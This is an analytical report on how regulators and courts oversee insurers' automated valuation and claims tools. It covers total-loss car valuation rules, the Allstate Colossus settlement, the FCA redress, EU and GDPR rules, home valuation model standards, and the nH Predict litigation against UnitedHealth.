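Some states go further and regulate how insurers value a written-off car. The table compares California's rule, as a federal court quoted it in 2009, with Washington's current rule.

| | California (2009 text) | Washington (from October 18, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable vehicle | Same manufacturer and model type, same or newer model year, similar body, options and mileage | Same make and model, same or newer model year, similar body, options, mileage and overall condition |
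| Date and place | In the local market within 90 days of the final offer | Within 90 days of the loss and normally within 150 miles |
| Deductions | Measurable, itemised and appropriate in amount. The insurer may not use a deduction it cannot support. | For options, mileage, condition or earlier unrepaired damage, itemised in dollars |
| What the claimant sees | A full written explanation with the offer | An explanation of each deduction, and the valuation report on request |

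Other states have similar wording. Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 836-080-0240*, for example, requires deductions to be "measurable, discernible, itemized".

California's rule also addressed the negotiation adjustment. It required insurers to start from a comparable vehicle's asking price or actual sale price, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Garner v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*. An adjusted price is neither, because it is a sale price predicted from other cars' sales. The state's regulator said it wanted to stop insurers from using the lowest price a dealer would accept from a skilled negotiator paying cash. It thought the value should reflect what a buyer "with average negotiating skills" would pay.

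Insurers sued in 2003 to block the rule, arguing that asking prices would inflate valuations because buyers almost always pay less. Both sides accepted that actual sale prices were the best measure, but the valuation companies didn't have them. Under a 2004 settlement, the price requirement would start 60 days after the state's motor vehicle department made sales data available. CCC began receiving data in August 2004, but Mitchell received none until May 2008, and the department could give each price only to within $200.

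Arnesha Garner's car was written off in April 2007. State Farm offered $15,993, using a Mitchell report that cut advertised prices by 7.26%. Garner said that this cut and a deduction for the age of the advertisements had lowered the offer by $1,564. The judge held that the price requirement already applied to State Farm, but left the car's value to an appraisal.

On a car advertised at $20,000, a 7.26% deduction is $1,452, so data that gave the sale price to within $200 would settle most of the dispute. Letting insurers use asking prices instead will make valuations too high if buyers do bargain, and other policyholders help to pay for that. But a regulator can reasonably prefer a small, visible overpayment to a prediction that claimants can't check.

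Washington has an older provision that comes closer to testing the valuation itself, because it checks whether the payment can replace the lost car. If a driver receives $18,200 and finds within 35 days that the only comparable vehicle for sale costs $18,900, the insurer must find one for $18,200, pay the $700 difference, buy the $18,900 vehicle for the driver or go to appraisal. The provision helps only drivers who know about it and keep looking after they have been paid.

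Missouri has chosen guidance instead. In March 2026, the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance warned insurers that valuation software can undervalue totalled cars. If the software has already lowered the comparable vehicles' prices for wear, an adjuster shouldn't deduct for the same wear again. The department advised insurers to avoid adjustments based on haggling, and to keep the software's weighting and condition settings in the claim file because an auditor needs them. The bulletin doesn't have the force of law (Romero, 2026, *Missouri warns auto insurers*), so a Missouri driver would have to rely on the state's general claims laws to challenge an adjustment.

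### Washington's October 2026 update

The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Rule-Making Order* (2026) cites the move from on-site inspections to AI and photographs as one reason for updating the rules. The rules refer to databases, estimating software and computerised sources, but don't mention AI. They make insurers responsible for the accuracy of their evaluations, including those that others make on their behalf. This responsibility, which used to cover only actual cash value, now covers any amount owed under the policy, so an insurer is still responsible if a vendor's photo tool produces a repair estimate that is too low.

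The update also bars insurers from making a driver accept a photo-only evaluation as a condition of coverage, and requires them to mention the option of an in-person inspection when the driver first reports the claim. If the driver disputes the amount after a virtual inspection, the insurer has to inspect the car within five business days, unless the two agree on another time. If the shop finds hidden damage later, the insurer has five business days to respond to the repair supplement.

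Two provisions could restrict straight-through processing. An insurer that refuses to pay all or part of a claim may not rely solely on a database or estimating software for its investigation, which includes assessing the value of the damage. When it prepares a repair estimate for a car, it must rely on a "competent person" with relevant training and experience. An estimate that nobody reviewed probably wouldn't satisfy this requirement. An insurer might argue that a competent person had set up and tested the tool, but the rule doesn't specify whether that is enough.

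If a claimant asks, an insurer that uses software or a survey for labour rates or material prices must also disclose when and where the data was collected and which businesses supplied it. This would have helped the New York body shop that never saw the survey behind State Farm's labour rate. Vendors may resist naming the contractors who answer their surveys, but the provision has no exception for trade secrets.

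CCC Intelligent Solutions (2025) objected to a proposal requiring evidence of comparable vehicles' condition. It said that its database held about eight million vehicles, and that the draft required evidence for cars found through a database but not for the same cars found another way. It later called a revised draft vague and said it could make valuations slower and more expensive (CCC Intelligent Solutions). Under the final rule, the insurer must supply photographs and documents only if the claimant asks and the insurer used a comparable vehicle's condition to reduce the payment. This seems fair, because an insurer that has no evidence of a car's condition can leave out the deduction.

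The requirements for valuation software are weaker. The software must cover at least 85% of makes and models over at least 15 years and produce "statistically valid" values, but the rules set no maximum error. Many of the new rights also apply only if a claimant makes a request.

### The Colossus settlement

Regulators first examined a national insurer's claims software in detail in 2009. Allstate used a program called Colossus to help value injuries from car accidents. An adjuster entered the medical details, and the program applied about 10,000 rules to give the injury a severity score. It then used a curve to convert the score into a range of dollar values for pain and suffering and similar losses. Allstate "tuned" the program every 12 to 18 months by updating the curve for each of 119 regions to match recent settlements.

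The examination took 18 months. According to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), examiners reviewed more than a million pages and data on nearly two million claims. They found that Allstate needed to manage more closely how it chose claims for tuning and how many it used in each region. Automotive Fleet reports that tuning had not been uniform across regions. CLM, an association for claims professionals, reports that regional managers had too much discretion over it.

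The examiners found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the tuning and no "institutional issues involving underpayment". But they didn't open individual claim files, because they decided after the data analysis that a file review was unnecessary. The data could show whether Allstate's payments followed a pattern, but not what any particular injury was worth.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million without admitting wrongdoing. None of the money went to claimants. The four lead states received $200,000 towards their expenses, and the other $9.8 million was for training examiners to monitor claims software. Claims Journal reported that 45 states shared in the settlement.

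The company also had to tell claimants that its adjusters might use Colossus. It could not require adjusters to settle solely on the program's figure, or reward them for settling above or below it. It had to follow a fixed procedure for tuning, which its internal auditors would check. The main test in that procedure was:

payment rate = total amount paid ÷ total amount Colossus recommended

Allstate would aim for a rate of 1.00 and generally adjust the curve if the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02. This keeps the program in line with recent payments, but it can't detect payments that are too low. Suppose 100 injuries are each worth $10,000, Colossus recommends $8,000 for each and adjusters pay that amount. The payment rate is $800,000 ÷ $800,000 = 1.00, so the program passes even though claimants receive $200,000 too little.

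The procedure did have some good features. Staff could exclude a claim as untypical only if a factor that Colossus didn't consider had significantly influenced the payment, and headquarters had to recheck at least 10% of the exclusions. These limits applied to both unusually high and unusually low payments, whereas J.D. Power's exclusion of cars that sold at or above the advertised price was one-sided.

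The Consumer Federation of America (2012) still thought regulators needed to oversee these programs better and understand how insurers could manipulate them. The agreement expired at the end of 2015. In 2026, the NAIC was still testing a standard set of questions about AI, which suggests the training money did not produce a lasting method for examining claims software.

### What regulators have found since

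Washington State's insurance regulator fined Allstate $25,000 in 2024 over its handling of one car damage claim. Allstate first paid $8,816, which the repair shop said was too little to restore the car. An umpire set the amount at $29,395, which Allstate reduced to $27,607 because of a policy limit (Repairer Driven News, 2024). Allstate had also wrongly told the policyholder that it was too late for an appraisal because the repairs were finished (Repairer Driven News, 2024). The regulator could act on the low payment without proving how Allstate had produced the estimate. But the final payment was $18,791 more than the first, so a fine of this size would deter an insurer only if few such cases escaped notice.

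The California Department of Insurance examined State Farm General's claims from the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Its *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) lists 398 alleged violations in a random selection of 220 files, with at least one in 114 of the files (52%).

Most of the violations concerned delays, letters and other procedures. The most common, with 79 instances, was a missing or late notice that State Farm needed more time. About a tenth concerned the valuation directly. State Farm made 20 unreasonably low offers, and in 21 cases it depreciated parts of a house that owners don't normally repair or replace. Estimating software can repeat the depreciation error if an adjuster applies depreciation to the wrong lines of an estimate. The report has no information on whether software caused any of these errors.

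The examination recovered $41,914.90 for claimants, an average of about $191 per file. Multiplying that average by the number of State Farm's fire claims would be misleading, because examiners took 70 files from each of three groups of very different sizes. They also checked the files against the law and did not revalue every house, so the total could miss underpayments where the estimate looked reasonable in the file.

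State Farm accepted many of the findings but often described them as unintentional errors in particular files that did not amount to unfair practices under the statute. The regulator has since started legal action. From January 1, 2027, California will also be able to fine insurers up to $20,000 for each violation they fail to fix after an examination (Alin, 2026, *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations*). This gives insurers a much stronger reason to correct software settings that examiners flag.

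### The UK's review of payouts for written-off and stolen cars

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly. Since July 2023, its Consumer Duty has also required them to deliver good outcomes for customers and monitor whether they do. Neither rule prescribes how insurers should value a claim.

The FCA's *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) covered 12 insurers with about 70% of the market. All of them used trade guides to retail prices, but some paid less than the guide prices on average. The FCA took this as a sign that some customers had been treated unfairly, although it hadn't examined individual cases.

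Deductions were a large part of the problem. Some insurers deducted for ordinary wear that the guide price already reflected, or deducted for cleaning and polishing without inspecting the car. Most took off 20% if the car had been written off before, without considering how serious the earlier damage was.

Insurers also sometimes made a low first offer and expected to raise it if the customer objected, even when the customer had no new information. Two people with identical cars could then receive different amounts because only one of them complained. The FCA said a first offer should be the insurer's best estimate of the car's market value. It found that most insurers did not record how often they raised first offers, by how much or why. Without those records, an insurer can't tell whether its first offers are consistently too low.

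Outsourcing made oversight worse. One insurer monitored its outside claims handlers only through complaints, and another relied on a yearly audit of a small sample. The FCA says insurers remain accountable for work they outsource, which would cover a vendor's valuation software as well as its staff.

The FCA later contacted six more insurers, bringing its coverage to about 90% of the market. It expects about 270,000 drivers to receive £200 million, an average of roughly £740 each. Insurers had already paid £129 million of this to almost 150,000 people when the FCA announced the total. Direct Line had to review five years of claims, and Admiral set aside £50 million. The main fault was an automatic deduction for damage that insurers assumed a car already had, which particularly hurt drivers who had looked after their cars. Software that applies a standard deduction to every car could easily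 repeat this mistake, although insurers can make it without AI.

### Why the FCA could get money for a whole group

Most of the US appeals courts that considered the negotiation adjustment held that each driver would have to show that the insurer had paid less than the car was worth. The FCA instead asked whether insurers could justify their deductions. An insurer that deducted £500 for dents nobody had seen could not justify it, whatever the car was worth.

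The FCA's approach also made the insurers find the affected drivers and calculate what they were owed, using files they already had. In *Clippinger*, Judge Bush worried about the cost of appraising 90,000 vehicles. The British redress covers three times as many drivers, which suggests that a large review is possible when the insurer has to do it. The British one was probably easier, though, because a file can show whether anyone recorded damage to a car but not how much a typical buyer would have bargained.

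Britain also has a more widely accepted starting point for a car's value. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, compares several trade guides. If they differ significantly and the insurer's figure seems unfair, the ombudsman uses the highest guide price unless there is evidence for a different value. In the American cases, insurers could use other price guides to argue that a driver had already received enough.

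The British approach has weaknesses too. The FCA's announcement gives totals but no formula, so outsiders can't check whether each driver received the right amount. Drivers also had to rely on the regulator to act, and some claims were several years old by the time it did.

A clear rule about deductions can make group compensation possible in court, as well as through a regulator as in Britain. In *Jama*, a US court let Washington drivers sue together because the state's rules didn't permit the negotiation adjustment at any size. US regulators can also recover money through examinations, as California did from State Farm, but the Colossus settlement paid for training and left claimants to pursue their own cases.

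### The EU's AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The EU adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, but its strictest requirements don't cover most car and home claims. They apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not pricing car and home insurance or estimating damage to a car or house. A claims tool could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if it analysed a caller's voice to infer their emotions.

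Because of this omission, the Act does not require vendors of photo-estimating tools to state how accurate their tools are and how that accuracy was measured, as developers of high-risk systems must do in their instructions for users. A European insurer, like an American one, may therefore be told that a tool is "92% accurate" with no explanation of the figure.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The requirements would not cover a tool that assesses car damage from photos, whichever date applies. The Act's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot does apply to insurance claims, and its start date was also August 2, 2026.

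The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, addressed part of the gap left by the EU AI Act in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management. The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, which include most claims tools. EIOPA expects insurers to assess each system's risk and choose controls to match, covering fairness, data quality, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security.

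Like the NAIC's model bulletin, the opinion creates no new legal duties, lets insurers use lighter controls for lower-risk tools and sets no maximum error. It should help supervisors ask for evidence of accuracy, but the amount a driver can claim still depends mainly on the policy and national law.

### Limits on automated decisions in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a more direct right. It restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a claim would probably qualify. Underpaying a claim by €50 might not seem significant, but the insurer would still be deciding how much it owes under a contract.

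Article 22 allows an insurer to use straight-through processing if the automated decision is necessary for the contract, the customer explicitly consents or the law authorises it. When the insurer relies on the contract or consent, it has to let the customer request human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. These safeguards apply only after the decision.

An insurer wouldn't avoid Article 22 by having a person approve every figure without looking, because human involvement has to be meaningful. Using a vendor might not avoid it either. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score if an insurer almost always follows it.

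The UK inherited these rules but relaxed them in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions while keeping the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

In 2025, the Court of Justice also ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. An insurer that automatically priced the cracked bumper might therefore have to explain which damage the software found in the driver's photographs and how that damage led to the offer. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few drivers could understand it.

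## How home valuation and health insurance handle the same problem

Mortgage lenders and health insurers also use estimating software and must also check whether its figures are right. A lender may use a model to value a house before lending against it, and a health insurer may use one to predict how long a patient will need nursing care. House values are easier to check than damage estimates because many houses later sell. Predictions about care are harder to check because nobody can observe how a patient would have recovered with a longer stay.

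### The US rule on home valuation models

An automated valuation model estimates what a home would sell for, using data such as its size, location and recent sales nearby. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, required federal agencies to set quality standards for these models. Six agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), did so jointly. FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) gives October 1, 2025 as the rule's effective date.

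The rule applies to mortgage originators, and to companies that issue securities backed by mortgages, when they use a model to value the home that secures a loan (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal agencies issue final automated valuation model quality control rule* (2024)). It doesn't apply to an insurer that values the same home after a fire. Companies covered by the rule need policies and controls designed to:

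- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against data manipulation
- avoid conflicts of interest
- test and review random samples
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

The agencies took most of this from the Act and added the standard on discrimination themselves, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Final rule on quality control standards for automated valuation models*.

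Someone could manipulate a home valuation simply by entering a fourth bedroom that doesn't exist. A loan officer who earns commission has a conflict of interest if they run three models and keep the highest value. Similarly, an insurance adjuster who marks a normal roof as heavily used can cut its value by thousands of dollars, and a manager whose bonus depends on lower claim payments shouldn't choose the software's settings.

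The standard on random samples is the most useful for accuracy, and the NAIC's model bulletin has nothing as specific. A lender can't meet this standard by checking only the valuations that borrowers complain about. But the rule lets each company design its own procedures according to its size and risk, as National Mortgage News' *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized* reports. Two lenders could therefore test very different numbers of homes and accept very different levels of error.

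### Why the model must not see the price

The usual way to test a home valuation is to save the model's estimate, wait for the home to sell and compare the two:

error = (estimate − sale price) ÷ sale price

The test works only if the model made its estimate without knowing the final price or the seller's asking price, which reveals most of the same information. In the invented example below, the model values five homes before their owners advertise them and again after the asking prices appear. The second valuation is a weighted average of the asking price (80%) and the model's first estimate (20%).

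| Sale price | Asking price | Estimate before listing | Estimate after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $410,000 | $372,000 (−7.0%) | $402,400 (+0.6%) |
| $250,000 | $255,000 | $270,000 (+8.0%) | $258,000 (+3.2%) |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $291,000 (−3.0%) | $298,200 (−0.6%) |
| $500,000 | $510,000 | $550,000 (+10.0%) | $518,000 (+3.6%) |
| $350,000 | $355,000 | $336,000 (−4.0%) | $351,200 (+0.3%) |

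The median error, ignoring sign, falls from 7% to 0.6%. The model is mostly repeating the sellers' asking prices, so it hasn't become any better at valuing houses. But the average signed error rises from +0.8% to +1.4%, because these sellers asked for slightly more than they got.

A homeowner who wants to refinance a mortgage usually hasn't put the home up for sale, so there is no asking price to copy and the 7% figure is the relevant one. A vendor could truthfully quote 0.6%, but that figure comes from a test that doesn't apply to this loan.

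Even a properly blind test has gaps. It covers only homes that sell, which may differ from homes that don't. The owner might also renovate the kitchen between the estimate and the sale, or sell cheaply to a relative. A tester can reasonably exclude such sales, but should set the rules for doing so in advance and apply them equally to high and low prices. J.D. Power's treatment of used-car sales shows what can happen when exclusions aren't handled this way.

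### A blind test for damage claims

The random reinspections described earlier are already close to a blind test for damaged cars, but the insurer would also have to hide the repair shop's estimate from the tool. That estimate is the equivalent of a home's asking price. If a driver uploads it with the photographs and the tool can read it, a close match shows very little about whether the tool can recognise damage. The tester should also remove any photographs taken after the repair began.

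Damage claims also need blinding in the other direction, so that the tool's estimate doesn't influence the figure it is checked against. A buyer and seller normally agree on a price without seeing the lender's valuation, although an estimate on a public website might influence them. But a repair shop often starts from the insurer's figure and has to argue for every addition. In the bumper example, if the shop had settled for $1,300 instead of $1,445, the tool's $365 error would have appeared to be only $220. An inspector who had seen the tool's estimate could also choose a figure closer to it.

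Before the inspections start, the insurer should give the tool's estimates to someone outside the claims department, so nobody can quietly replace them after seeing the results. This test would cost far more than looking up a sale price, which is probably one reason home valuation models get tested more often.

### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people 65 and over. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for a patient to recover in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to manage this care for UnitedHealth's plans and some other insurers.

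According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how much physical function they might regain, what help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital. The patients suing UnitedHealth say the tool compares each person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

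An estimate like this can help staff order a walking frame and arrange home care in time for a patient who is likely to go home in two weeks. The dispute is about whether UnitedHealth also used the estimate to decide when to stop paying.

### The allegations and UnitedHealth's answer

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for nursing care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped. The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later, according to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* of April 2024.

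The complaint alleges that naviHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the days the tool projected and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the claim about targets comes from the health news site STAT, which based it on internal company documents.

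On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. A 1% target would make more sense as an average across many patients than as a limit for each one. An average could still put pressure on staff, because giving one patient an extra week would mean cutting seven days from other patients' stays. Employees would then have a reason to follow the tool even when they knew it was wrong, which would go well beyond automation bias.

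It would also ruin the most obvious test of the tool, which is to compare its projections with actual stays. If a patient needs 20 days but the tool projects 14 and the insurer stops paying then, the patient may go home because they can't afford to stay. The record then shows a 14-day stay, so the projection looks accurate. If such records went into the database, later projections would be too short as well.

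UnitedHealth denies all of this, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, rejects the allegations about the 1% target and discipline. According to its earlier memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. The memorandum states that these physicians use Medicare's criteria to decide whether to deny coverage, without relying on nH Predict.

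If that is accurate, UnitedHealth has a much better safeguard than an appraiser who clicks "approve". But the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. A short projection could lead to an earlier review, and an earlier chance of denial, even if the physician never sees the projection. Coordinators are responsible for the schedule and can choose a later date, and how often they do so would be good evidence of how much the tool matters.

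### Why reversals on appeal don't give the error rate

The patients say in their complaint that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on their allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but haven't yet proved it. UnitedHealth denies it and says the number appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

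The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but its source for that figure covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). These figures cover many kinds of care and every insurer, so they don't measure nH Predict either, but they are enough to show the problem with the 90% figure.

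Out of 1,000 denials, about 115 would lead to an appeal and 93 of those appeals would succeed. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the results would show only whether those 115 denials were right, because nobody would have reviewed the other 885.

| If the unappealed denials were | Wrong denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 93 | 9.3% |
| All wrong | 978 | 97.8% |

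The appeals are therefore consistent with almost any error rate from 9% to 98%. The true rate is probably below 81% if people mainly appeal when they have a strong case. It could be higher if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable.

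Even the share of denials that are wrong isn't the tool's error rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in its newer data. If 90% of those denials were wrong and every approval was right, the insurers would have decided about 11% of requests wrongly. That would still be terrible for the people they refused, but it is far below 90%. And if a physician makes the final decision, a wrong denial could come from the physician, the tool or both.

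An independent reviewer restored Glennette Kell's nursing coverage on September 27, 2023, but UnitedHealth had issued another denial the day before. The same reviewer rejected Kell's next appeal on October 10. Both decisions could have been right, because a patient may need care one week and not two weeks later. If someone counts only one of these appeals, whether they record an error depends on which one they choose.

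Independent clinicians could measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. If they reviewed 400 and judged 120 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. They should also review some approvals, to find patients for whom the insurer paid longer than necessary.

### Where the case stands

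A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the lawsuits over written-off cars, the patients could win or lose without anyone determining whether the tool is accurate.

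In its March 9 *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to disclose what it designed nH Predict to do, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The court cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong. It also doesn't show whether the tool caused them, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well.

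No witness had given a deposition about the facts by August 10, 2026, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). In May, Elkins (2026) set a timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The patients' request to sue as a class was due on December 31, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the judge extended one deadline in September and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

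### The three fields compared

| | Home valuation | Car and property damage | Length of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone observe the right answer? | Often, if the home sells soon afterwards | Sometimes, if someone takes the car apart | Never in full |
| Who gains from an error? | A high value helps the borrower get the loan and the loan officer earn commission | A low estimate saves the insurer money, and a high one benefits the claimant or repairer | A short stay saves the insurer money, unless the patient returns to hospital |
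| Can the affected person detect it? | Partly, by looking at local sale prices | Often not, if they take cash | They know that payment has stopped, but may not know what the tool projected |
| Who may test the tool? | Lenders have to, and outsiders can where sale prices are public | Mainly the insurer, though examiners can pull claim files | Mainly the insurer. The patients' lawyers can get documents about the design but not the code |

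The right length of stay for a patient depends partly on what would have happened with a longer or shorter one. Carol Clemens, another patient in the lawsuit, fell at home three days after leaving a nursing facility, according to the complaint. Her fall suggests that the stay was too short, but some patients also fall after longer stays. Comparing similar patients who received different amounts of care would show whether longer stays help on average, but not how many days Clemens needed.

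Regulators can still learn from comparing insurers. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing care overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23% (24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), citing a federal inspector general's report). Differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of that range, though regulators can't tell from these figures which insurer was right. Insurance regulators could make the same comparison for photo estimates by asking insurers that use the same tool how much they add to its initial estimate for similar cars.

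Testing a tool doesn't always require its source code. Someone checking a home valuation needs only the saved estimate and the sale price. UnitedHealth has offered the patients' lawyers claims data and a sample of patient files. If these include the original projections, an expert could compare them with independent clinical reviews without knowing how nH Predict works. The code would matter for explaining and fixing errors.

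A large customer may have the bargaining power to demand more from an insurer than a single policyholder can. Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans in September 2026, and its comptroller wants similar rules for every health plan the state regulates (Golvala (2026), in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A company that insures thousands of vans could likewise ask its insurer for blind test results before renewing its policy.

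### Where the comparison fails

A median error that is small enough for mortgage lending may be far too large for settling claims. In the table of home valuations, the model valued a $250,000 home at $270,000. A lender that advanced 80% of that estimate would have lent $216,000, which is still less than the home is worth. But an insurer that makes a $20,000 error on a claim pays $20,000 too much or too little.

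The nH Predict case is also about coverage rather than valuation. UnitedHealth's physicians decide whether a patient still qualifies for care, and the patient then receives either all of the next day's care or none. A photo tool whose estimates are 5% too low underpays the driver a little on every claim. A projection that is 5% too short may make no difference to most patients but cause a few to lose their place in a nursing facility. The average error is therefore a fairly good measure of the harm to drivers but a poor measure of the harm to patients.

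An insurer that discovers it underpaid a driver can send the money later with interest, as British insurers are doing for written-off cars. A health insurer can refund a family's nursing bills, but it can't give a patient back the weeks of therapy they missed. Random checks after the insurer's decision therefore protect patients less than drivers, and patients need an independent review before the insurer stops paying.
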